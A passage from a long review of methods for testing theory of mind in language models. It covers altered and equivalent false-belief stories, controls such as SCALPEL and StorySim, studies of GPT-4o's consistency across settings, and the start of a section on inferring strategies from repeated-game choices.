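Even the higher figures come from plots that the search selected because the model did badly on them. Such a search can make a fairly good model look poor. For example, a model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time, regardless of the story, has about a 75% chance of getting at least three of four questions wrong on one or more of 50 unrelated stories. Someone who kept only those stories would report a score of 25% or less.

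Sclar and colleagues also tested each model on plots selected against the others, using random samples of 1,000 questions, including second-order ones. GPT-4o scored 61% on plots selected against itself and 68% on those selected against Llama. Llama scored 57% on plots selected against itself and 60% on those selected against GPT-4o. Scores on plots selected against another model are a better guide to ability than 9% or 0%, but still a pessimistic one, because different models may share weaknesses.

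Letting the program include secret watching and distraction didn't always make the plots harder. When characters only moved objects between containers, allowing these actions lowered Llama's score from 18% to 0% and GPT-4o's from 40% to 25%. But when characters also carried objects between rooms, GPT-4o's score rose from 9% without these actions to 16% with them allowed.

The models did worst on questions that every character would answer the same way. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of those where the answer depended on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably keep track of the state of the world, which they would need to do before tracking beliefs about it. That is plausible, but their example of such a question, "Where does X think Anne is right now?", is still about a belief. A model that assumed characters were usually mistaken would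 get it wrong even if it knew exactly where Anne was.

Wrong answer keys don't explain the low scores, since human judgement agreed with the program's answers on 99 of 100 questions checked. Agreement fell to 89% after a language model rewrote the plots as natural prose. This rewriting can add ambiguities, so Sclar and colleagues test models on the bare plots.

### People fail some of the same items

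Ullman assumed, without testing people, that his alterations wouldn't trouble anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested both people and models. They used three stories, including Ullman's story about the cat, and made five versions of each: the standard one and the four alterations from the lower half of the table above. Each of 757 people read a single story, and each model answered every story 15 times in separate chats.

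People passed when the story included a message about the move or when the question was about the person who moved the object. They failed when the containers were see-through and when the object sat on something instead of inside it. In those two versions, they tended, like the models, to say that the character would look for the object where the character had left it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same two versions and also the one with the message.

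This changes how much each failure counts. To illustrate with invented figures, if a belief tracker passes the see-through version only 30% of the time and a model following the familiar script passes it 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that a model tracks beliefs by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is a small change. If a belief tracker passes the version with the message 95% of the time and a script follower still passes 5%, a failure divides those odds by 19. GPT-4's failure to take account of the message is therefore much stronger evidence that it doesn't track beliefs than its failure with glass containers. Even that evidence is mixed, since Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 83.3% of similar questions correctly when someone had told the character about the move.

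Strachan and colleagues point out that in the two versions people failed, the character learns where the object is only after returning to the room, while in the other two the character already knows. The see-through version ends soon after John enters the room and doesn't mention him glancing around or noticing the cat, so the reader has to imagine both.

The wording of Ullman's see-through version also hints at the wrong answer. It keeps the last sentence of the original, "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." This is true, since John didn't see Mark move the cat, but it encourages the reader to think that John is still mistaken about where the cat is. Asking where he will *look for* the cat also suggests that he hasn't already seen it. These hints can't fully explain people's errors, because the version with the message ends with the same sentence, which almost contradicts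 the phone call, and people still passed.

A reviewer of the study tested GPT-4 on another altered item, described in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024). Anna puts two concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only *thinks about* taking the tickets out. She moves them to the front pocket after Anna comes back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer remarked that psychologists who have read many Sally-Anne stories might make the same mistake when skimming. However, the story leaves out whether Anna saw Beth move the tickets, so "side pocket" isn't clearly wrong.

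If a psychologist skimmed the ticket story and answered "side pocket", nobody would conclude that the psychologist lacks theory of mind, and the same caution applies to a model. But the human errors don't show that models and people fail for the same reason, or that either group worked out what John could see. Strachan and colleagues note that both may have followed the familiar script or overlooked the physical fact that John could see through the container.

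### Locating the failure with SCALPEL

An auxiliary demand is anything an item requires besides the ability it is meant to test. A see-through container adds several such demands, because the model has to infer that people can see through the container, that someone reading its label will look at it, and that someone who looks will recognise what is inside. An error in any of these inferences could lead to the familiar answer.

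Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models went wrong. Using a method they call SCALPEL, they added one missing inference at a time to the text and checked whether the score improved. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the correct answer is ice cream because she can see what is in the container. Each model answered every version of every story 20 times.

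| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A "transparent" container | 22% | 20% |
| A "see-through" container | 19% | 20% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
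| Anna reads, looks and recognises what the container says | Not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads, looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help, so not knowing the word is unlikely to be the main problem. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but both models still did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4's large improvement came when the story stated that she recognised the contents.

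The last two rows are controls for that improvement. The version in which Anna recognises what the container says tests whether the gain came from the story's length, since putting more words between the label and the question might weaken the label's influence. This version is about as long, but GPT-4 scored only 27% on it. The version with "visualises" tests whether any mention of Anna's mental life would produce the same gain. It raised the score to 56%, so mentioning her mental life explains part of the gain but not all of it.

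Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 wasn't just matching the story to familiar ones, because adding a sentence about recognition doesn't make the story any more like the original test. This is good evidence against a fixed rule such as "choose what the label says". But "recognises what is inside" nearly states the answer, since the model then only has to infer that Anna is delighted by something she knows to be ice cream. GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge when the story stated it, but usually failed to infer it from what she could see.

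Whether this excuses GPT-4's errors depends on what counts as theory of mind. A test of social reasoning shouldn't penalise a model for not knowing that clear plastic is see-through, which is knowledge about materials. But children's false-belief tasks do rely on knowing that people learn what is in front of them by looking, since Sally is mistaken because she didn't see the move. Pi and colleagues accept that such inferences are arguably part of theory of mind. Their results therefore show that GPT-4 doesn't lack the relevant knowledge about materials, but they still suggest a weakness in its social reasoning.

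### Questions about the world as a control

Researchers can ask a second question about the same story that requires the same auxiliary skills as the first but not theory of mind. If a model answers the second question correctly but fails the first, it probably has difficulty reasoning about minds.

Getachew and Saparov built such questions into StorySim, their story generator. In the main comparison, characters walk between rooms for 100 events, and each can see where another goes only if they are in the same room. The second-order belief question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching question about the world is "When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?" A third version replaces the people with objects that an unnamed force moves.

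The models included GPT-4 and several from 2026, among them GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family. All did far better on questions about the world than on questions about beliefs. On the belief questions, GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4. Whether people or objects were moving made little difference for most models. The stories aren't too hard for people, since 12 students averaged 96% on belief questions from the same generator.

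The world question rules out some explanations for the gap between the scores, because a model that answers it correctly can cope with the long story and the odd sentences, find an event, and report what happened next. But the world question specifies which event to find. To answer the belief question, a model must first work out that Bob's view of Charlie's belief depends on the last time all three were together. The gap could reflect difficulty identifying that event as well as difficulty reasoning about beliefs. A closer control would ask about something else that goes out of date, such as where Alice is heading in a photograph taken at that meeting.

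Getachew and Saparov conclude that accuracy on the world questions is an upper limit on accuracy on the belief questions. That holds for overall scores, but not always for individual stories. GPT-5.4 got 19 of the 100 world questions wrong but still answered the belief question correctly for 10 of those stories. If the world question tested a necessary step, this should almost never happen unless the model was guessing or had misread the wording.

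A low score can also reflect different kinds of error. In a related set of StorySim tests, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't give enough information, although the prompt stated that it did. DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space for its reasoning before it reached an answer, so in those cases it hadn't attributed a wrong belief to anyone. Other wrong answers named the first room in which the characters had met, which is the only one of these errors that looks like a shortcut. OpenAI's o3-mini made this mistake especially often on second-order questions, where it did worst of the models tested, although it had done best on first-order ones.

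### Reasoning models and new alterations

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, so later models may have learned the answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses new stories based on the same principles. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that is labelled "nike shoes" but contains toys. In another, Adu's flower is moved while he is at school. The study tested four reasoning models, all released before 2026, and also tested one of them, Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning switched off.

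Each type of alteration had one story with two questions. A correct answer with sound reasoning earned one point, and a partly correct one earned half a point. The table adds up the published scores and lists separately the two types that the models failed.

| Model | Five other types (out of 10) | Flower in see-through containers (out of 2) | Flower *on* things (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
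| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The models handled a friend's warning and a phone call, two changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. But the comparison uses only seven stories, and one badly written story can account for all the results on its type. The researchers also wrote a story about the person who moved the object, but left it out of their table of scores.

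Some of the lost points are doubtful. In one story, Jake, who can't read, is driving to Leiden and sees a sign with directions. The story doesn't settle which way he would turn, but GPT-5 scored zero on that question. Another question asks whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, "is delighted to find" a box that he knows contains toys. DeepSeek-R1 alternated between treating this as a claim to judge and as a fact from the story.

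The answers to the two failed types can also be disputed. In the second flower story, Adu puts his flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The expected answer to where he will look is the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. But the story ends as he walks in and adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. If the question is about where he turns first, "chest" is a sensible answer. Ullman's version mentioned that John looks around the room, but the new story leaves this out. Strachan and colleagues kept that sentence, and people still tended to give the familiar answer, as the models did on the new story.

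The researchers suggest that these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. Yet most of the reasoning models correctly answered what Jake believes about the see-through shoe box, which seems to require just as much picturing. That story includes the words "so you can see what is inside", while the flower stories have no such remark. Adding sentences one at a time, as Pi and colleagues did, would show whether the models need to be told that Adu can see the flower, that he looks at it, or that he recognises it.

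Anthropic's system displayed a summary of Claude's reasoning about the flower on the suitcase. According to the summary, Claude went through the events, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The summary included nothing about whether he could see the flower from the door. Someone who had noticed this ambiguity might have mentioned it before answering. This suggests that Claude cut its reasoning short because it recognised a familiar test, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

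The paper attributes the better scores to robustness rather than a new kind of reasoning. On this view, the underlying models could already solve such problems but were easily distracted, and training in written reasoning made them solve the problems more consistently. This fits an exchange in which Claude, with reasoning switched off, first answered that Jake, who had packed the toys and written the label himself, believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude corrected itself, though the question may have helped by hinting that something was wrong. A better test would sample many answers from a reasoning model and from the model it was trained from. If the earlier model gives some correct answers to every story that the reasoning model solves, then the training mainly improved reliability.

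The paper also cites 2025 results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that complicate the idea of a general gain in robustness. Kim's team tested models on a reworded version of ToMi with both false-belief questions and true-belief questions, where the usual answer is wrong for the true-belief ones.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
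| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

As o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed at about 64%. A tendency to assume that characters are mistaken would produce this pattern. Testing o3-mini only on false-belief stories would have suggested that longer reasoning made it better at tracking beliefs. Not every model showed the same decline on true beliefs, as OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on them with more reasoning effort.

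## Equivalent tests with different surface form

An equivalent item keeps the logical structure of a test item but replaces its surface form. Sally's marble might become a spreadsheet that Ines saves in a folder called Budget. She logs off, Tom moves the file to a folder called Archive, and Ines logs back in. The correct answer is that Ines will open Budget, just as Sally will look in the basket. An altered item instead keeps nearly all the words but changes the correct answer.

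The two controls detect different shortcuts. A model that has only memorised the Sally story should do badly on the story about Ines. A model that has learned the template will get both right, and only an altered item, such as one in which Tom emails Ines about the move, will show that it relies on the template. Shortcuts that depend on the order of events, such as the first-to-leave rule for Hi-ToM, also still work when the setting changes.

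### Building a matched pair

To build equivalent items, a researcher can follow four steps:

1. List everything that determines the answer, such as where the object starts and ends up, who sees the move, what each character learns later, and what each of them wants.
2. Give every entry on the list exactly one counterpart in the new setting.
3. Vary what shouldn't matter. Let Ines move the file in half the stories and Tom in the other half, and mention each folder first, and last, equally often.
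4. Keep each item linked to its counterpart when scoring the answers.

For the story about Ines, the list might look like this:

| Sally's room | Ines's computer |
|---|---|
| Basket and box | Budget and Archive folders |
| Sally leaves | Ines logs off |
| Sally watches Anne move the marble | Ines watches Tom's shared screen |
| Anne tells Sally about the move | Tom emails Ines about the move |
| Sally wants the marble | Ines wants to edit the spreadsheet |

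The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Many programs show a list of recent files when they open, so Ines might open the spreadsheet without choosing a folder, and Sally's room has no equivalent. The best check is to give both versions to people. If their answers to the two versions differ, the new setting has probably changed the problem. The new setting needn't contain any people. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* compares belief, photograph and code versions of one task.

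Items can be logically equivalent without being equally hard. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces 350 families of questions about general logic, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families. If the reformulations had been as easy as the base questions and the errors independent, that figure would have been about 95%.

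Changing the wording alone did little harm. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the base question and a version with the rule reversed, which takes an extra step to solve. Rewriting "Sally saw the move" as "it is not true that Sally failed to see the move" adds a similar step, so a model may answer wrongly because it mishandled the double negative, not because it misjudged Sally's mental state.

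### Comparing answers pair by pair

Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of items, one item in each pair set in a room and the other on a computer. These figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both items right | 78 | 62 |
| Only the room item right | 2 | 18 |
| Only the computer item right | 2 | 18 |
| Both items wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy in each setting | 80% | 80% |

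Both models average 80% accuracy in each setting, but their errors follow different patterns. When Model A fails an item, it nearly always fails the counterpart too, so its errors seem to follow the logical structure. Model B gets one item right and the other wrong in 36 of the 100 pairs. It gets both right in 62 pairs, close to the roughly 64 expected if success in one setting were unrelated to success in the other (0.8 × 0.8 × 100).

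A standard significance test can miss this difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare right and wrong answers on the same items:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the first answer is right, and $c$ is the number in which only the second is. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Model A scores 0.25 and Model B 0.03, so neither result is close to significant. The test detects whether one setting is harder than the other, and for both models the settings are about equally hard. To find out whether a model treats counterparts alike, a researcher also has to report how often it gets only one of them right.

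A model that samples its answers may give different ones to the same question, so some disagreement between equivalent wordings is just noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the effects of rewording and resampling on questions about facts, common misconceptions and school maths. It tested four models on three benchmarks, with seven equivalent wordings of each question. Rewording changed whether an answer was correct more often than resampling did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the questions about misconceptions, one model's answers disagreed in 6.6% of repeated samples and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings.

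High agreement can also mislead. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) points out that a model can be 87% consistent while ignoring the items. A model that picks the same answer 93% of the time, whatever the story, would reach that figure (0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87). The paper therefore subtracts the agreement that a model's general preference for one answer would produce and examines the remainder.

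### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, combined equivalent and altered items in one design. They used 12 stories from a 2023 study. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each story varies in four ways:

| What varies | Versions | Does the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|
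| What David knows | Marta moves the wine while he is out, or he watches her | Yes |
| The unfinished sentence | "David thinks the wine is in the", or "David goes to get the wine from the" | No |
| The place mentioned first | Garage or fridge | No |
| The place mentioned last | Garage or fridge | No |

Four two-way choices give 16 versions of each story and 192 passages in all. Each story therefore has eight equivalent false-belief items and eight equivalent true-belief items. The researchers mention each place exactly twice. They have David grab a drink from the fridge before he stores the wine when the fridge should be mentioned first, and they have Marta move the wine "into the fridge from the garage" when the garage should be mentioned last.

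A model that always names the last place mentioned will be right exactly half the time, as will one that always names the wine's first location. David also goes out for snacks in both the true-belief and false-belief versions, so his absence doesn't reveal the answer, which depends on whether Marta moved the wine before or after he left. The design still leaves some clues, since the sample true-belief passages use the word "watches" and the false-belief ones don't.

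For each passage, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places. They counted the model as *sensitive* to David's knowledge if the relative probabilities shifted reliably between the false-belief and true-belief versions. A model's general association of wine with fridges can distort its accuracy, but it mostly cancels out in this measure because it affects both versions.

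Of 41 open-weight models, 14 (34%) were sensitive to David's knowledge, all in the right direction. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, from the OLMo 2 family, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the original study, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time, and their answers depended on David's knowledge much more than any model's did.

The 34% is not a good estimate of the share of language models that can do this. The sample included many small models, and 12 stories give little power to detect a weak effect, especially after correcting for testing 41 models. Seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%. The study left out the leading commercial models.

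Two versions intended to be equivalent also turned out to differ slightly. Both people and models named the wine's original location more often after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get". Trott and colleagues suggest that "David thinks the wine is in the garage" hints that it isn't there. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. A researcher who had tested only models might have concluded that they were misled by the wording, although people's answers change in much the same way.

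### The same stories during training

A follow-up study, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), gave the 192 passages to models saved at many points during training. Accuracy rose above chance only in the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and only late in training. The smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance after 4 trillion tokens, so a large amount of text was not enough alone. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, also stayed near chance, so size was not enough alone either.

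Average accuracy concealed big differences between versions. These are the figures for the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over its main training stage:

| | "David thinks" | "David goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| David has a false belief | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David has a true belief | 50.3% | 78.1% |

The verb affected the model's answers more than David's knowledge did. Switching from "goes to get" to "thinks" raised the share of answers naming the original location by an average of about 33 points, while making David's belief false raised it by only about 13. These averages include early checkpoints, from before the model could do the task. By the end of this stage, its accuracy on the hardest combination, a false belief with "goes to get", had risen slightly above chance, and later fine-tuning raised it further.

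Rivière and colleagues also asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself, so she must know where it is. After "Marta thinks", the model favoured the wrong place. It also leaned towards the wrong place when David was mistaken, although the question wasn't about him. It could report where the wine was and who had moved it, but it tended to name Marta even when asked who had put the wine in its first location. The model's confusion of David's knowledge with Marta's is a stronger objection to it than the effect of "thinks", which is a weak one because people might also take the word as a hint that Marta is wrong.

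*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found that scores on false-belief and true-belief tests diverged as OLMo 2 models were trained. Larger models generally did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, and o3-mini showed a similar pattern when it reasoned for longer.

### From fruit to films

Trott and colleagues varied the wording but kept the plot, while Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, replaced the whole setting. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce actions. Such a model should give sensible predictions, apply in different settings, and work backwards from actions to mental states. They tested each requirement in a separate study.

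The first study used a scenario called ContainerWorld. Jason stands in a corner of a room beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes apples, oranges or both. Nine possible contents, nine possible beliefs and three sets of desires make 243 combinations. For each, the researchers described Jason's situation and mental states to GPT-4o and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

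They compared its answers with those of a rule-based model meant to reason as people do. The rule-based model predicts that Jason will go to the basket only if he believes that the box holds nothing he likes and that the basket holds something he likes. That happens in 36 of the 243 combinations, so the model predicts "box" 85% of the time.

MovieWorld, added in the second study, has the same structure. Alex is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language well, so he may be wrong about what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Each of the 243 combinations has exactly one counterpart, and the human-like model chooses the early film wherever it would have chosen the box.

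GPT-4o agreed with the human-like model more than with any of the simpler models in both worlds. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) gave the exact percentages in a draft with the same title. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two by arithmetic:

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human-like model | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Agreement with always choosing the box or early film | 74.1% | 45.3% |
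| Chose the basket or late film when the human-like model did | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Chose the basket or late film when the human-like model didn't | 29 of 207 | 97 of 207 |

The 87.2% looks less impressive given that a model would get 85% by always answering "box". Muchovej and colleagues reply that GPT-4o wasn't doing that, because its answers matched the always-box rule much less often than they matched the human-like model. The third row supports them, since GPT-4o chose the basket in nearly all the cases where Jason's beliefs and desires called for it and seldom in the others.

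### Comparing GPT-4o with itself

Comparing GPT-4o's answers with those of a human-like model can't reveal whether GPT-4o has a different but equally general theory. Muchovej and colleagues therefore correlated its answers in one world with its answers to the matching questions in the other. GPT-4o had to predict a character's actions and also infer his beliefs, desires, or both together from what he did.

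| Task | Matched questions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Infer beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Infer beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Infer desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

A single theory applied to two equivalent worlds should give correlations close to 1. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds, though they allow that its belief inferences may resemble one.

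The conclusion depends on whether waiting 85 minutes is equivalent to walking 50 steps. Someone at a festival might happily have dinner and see the later film, but not cross a room for an orange when there is an apple beside them. In 171 of the 243 combinations, the character's beliefs and desires favour neither option, so the choice can depend only on the walk or the wait. The researchers attribute the lower agreement in MovieWorld to the change from effort to time. They made this change so that superficial features couldn't account for success, and they regard the drop as a sign of fragility.

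Much of the low correlation in action predictions could come from a difference in how GPT-4o weighed waiting and walking. It chose the basket 63 times and the late film 133 times. Even if it had chosen the late film in every case where it chose the basket, the correlation between those choices could not have exceeded 0.54. This limit is only a rough guide, because the researchers correlated probabilities, not choices. But the observed correlation of 0.48 is close to it, which suggests that GPT-4o may have applied similar reasoning in both worlds and given less weight to waiting than to walking.

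The worlds also differ because Jason can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit, while Alex can't watch only the action half of an action romance. If Alex dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film, but the human-like model predicts he will go to the early film. This difference affects 18 combinations.

The questions may have differed too. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, includes the prompts. GPT-4o had to say which container John *would* take fruit from, but which screening Alex *should* go to. "Should" can be read as a request for advice, and the prompt also gave the films' real genres. A model trying to give helpful advice might use the real genres and ignore what Alex mistakenly believes.

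The low correlation for desires is harder to explain away, although many of those questions have no clear answer. For example, if Jason takes fruit from the nearby box believing it holds both kinds, he could have any of the three sets of desires. The high correlation for beliefs may also be misleading. The prompts gave the real contents, so GPT-4o could have answered, without reasoning from the characters' actions, that both believed the truth.

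### Working backwards from an action

GPT-4o might have a separate theory for each setting, one for fruit and another for films. The third study tested this by comparing GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences within each setting. These could be consistent without being humanlike. For example, if GPT-4o predicted that people who love action films go to romances, it could consistently infer that someone who goes to a romance loves action films.

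The stricter measure uses Bayes' rule to turn GPT-4o's own predictions into the inferences that should follow from them. For desires, with the real contents held fixed:

$$P(\text{desires} \mid \text{action}, \text{beliefs}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desires}, \text{beliefs}) \times P(\text{desires})$$

Suppose Jason believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that GPT-4o had given that action a probability of 0.95 if he likes only oranges, 0.05 if he likes both fruits and 0.02 if he likes only apples. If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability it assigns to his liking only oranges should now be about 0.93 (0.95 divided by the total, 1.02). The researchers calculated these probabilities for every situation and correlated them with GPT-4o's direct answers to questions such as "What are Jason's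 desires?"

In ContainerWorld, the correlations weren't positive. In MovieWorld, they were 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

These results depend on what GPT-4o should have assumed before it saw the action. People usually know what is in front of them, so a sensible reader might start by assuming that Jason's beliefs are correct. That reader's inferences would differ from figures calculated by treating every belief as equally likely, even if the inferences were perfectly consistent with the reader's predictions. According to the earlier report, its method also overestimated the probability of words made of several tokens, such as "dislikes", but this affected all the tasks and probably didn't change the findings much.

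Muchovej and colleagues recognised that GPT-4o might be consistent without following Bayes' rule, so they added a more lenient measure. They put the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action back into the question about actions, and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the original action. If it infers that Jason likes only oranges, it should predict that someone with that preference and Jason's beliefs will walk to the basket. GPT-4o can pass this test with many different mental states for the same action.

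| Inference | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

GPT-4o was inconsistent in both worlds, but its MovieWorld scores are too high to support the researchers' conclusion that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. The researchers expected scores close to 100%. A model that picked mental states at random would pass half the time, because each situation appears once with each of the two actions and any mental state leads GPT-4o to predict only one of them. The rate would be somewhat higher if the researchers left out actions that no mental state could explain. In ContainerWorld, the scores for desires and for joint inferences (10 correct out of 18) are close to the guessing rate. In MovieWorld, all three scores are far above it.

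### People, paraphrases and newer models

Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers for either world. They chose not to treat people as the standard, since a language model might have a theory of mind unlike ours, and the comparisons of GPT-4o with itself don't need one. But human answers could still help show whether the two worlds are equivalent in practice. If people's answers correlated at only 0.6 between fruit and films, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 would be weak evidence about what it lacks.

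A second version of ContainerWorld, with pears and plums in a chest and a drawer, would also help explain GPT-4o's inconsistency. If the model's answers correlated at 0.95 between the two versions, the drop to 0.48 would come from the move to films. If they correlated at only 0.6, small changes in wording would account for much of the inconsistency.

The study tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, without letting it reason in writing before answering. The researchers chose it as the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expect other language models to behave similarly, because earlier work found that such models struggle to learn causal structure from statistical patterns, but they accept that future models might develop a theory of mind. Muchovej and colleagues' 2025 conference abstract had limited the conclusion to GPT-4o, which fits the evidence better. Models can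 differ widely in consistency even when their accuracy is nearly the same. On Gu and Chen's logic questions, the reasoning model o4-mini answered 98.6% of the base questions correctly, almost exactly as many as GPT-5.4-mini, but o4-mini got every version right in 96.9% of the families, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

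## Inferring the process from patterns of choices

A test score counts right answers, but the individual choices contain more information. Different processes lead to different next moves and mistakes after the same events. If a model's choices fit the pattern expected from one process but not from the others being considered, researchers have some evidence about how the model chooses. Repeated games suit this approach because each round gives the player new evidence about a partner and requires another decision.

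### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Most theory-of-mind tests ask for a prediction, such as where Sally will look. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to make such predictions *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner *functional* theory of mind. In people the two usually go together, since someone who wants to catch Sally and expects her to go to the basket will wait there. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume the same of language models.

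They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They also asked the models to predict the partner's moves. To measure adaptation they used regret, the reward a player misses by not giving the best response:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Against a partner that always plays rock, a player who always plays paper has a regret of 0. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points and has a regret of 1.

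| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted nearly every move but still played hardly better than chance. Random play is the textbook solution to rock-paper-scissors because no opponent can exploit it, but it cannot exploit an opponent that never changes.

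So a model's answers about a partner need not guide what it does. This gap between answers and actions is weaker evidence about theory of mind itself. Predicting this partner only requires continuing the series "rock, rock, rock", which a program can do by counting, and acting on the prediction requires other skills. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238 per round. The model had nothing left to infer about the partner, so the remaining errors must have had another cause, such as trouble using the payoffs or a long record of play.

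The distilled reasoning model had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but predicted only 64% of its partner's moves. It may have chosen paper because paper kept winning, which doesn't require predicting the partner's moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the model's own.

### Three strategies for one game

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to distinguish such strategies using only the choices. They compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents. The agents were repeated runs of four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so they varied far less than 2,099 people would.

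In the inspection game, one of their two games, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer doesn't. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

An employee could simply learn from rewards. After working and receiving a reward $R$, this player moves the value of working, $V$, some way towards $R$:

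$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(R - V)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The value of shirking changes in the same way. A reward learner doesn't need to know that there is an employer.

A player who predicts the opponent instead keeps an estimate $p$ of the probability that the employer won't inspect:

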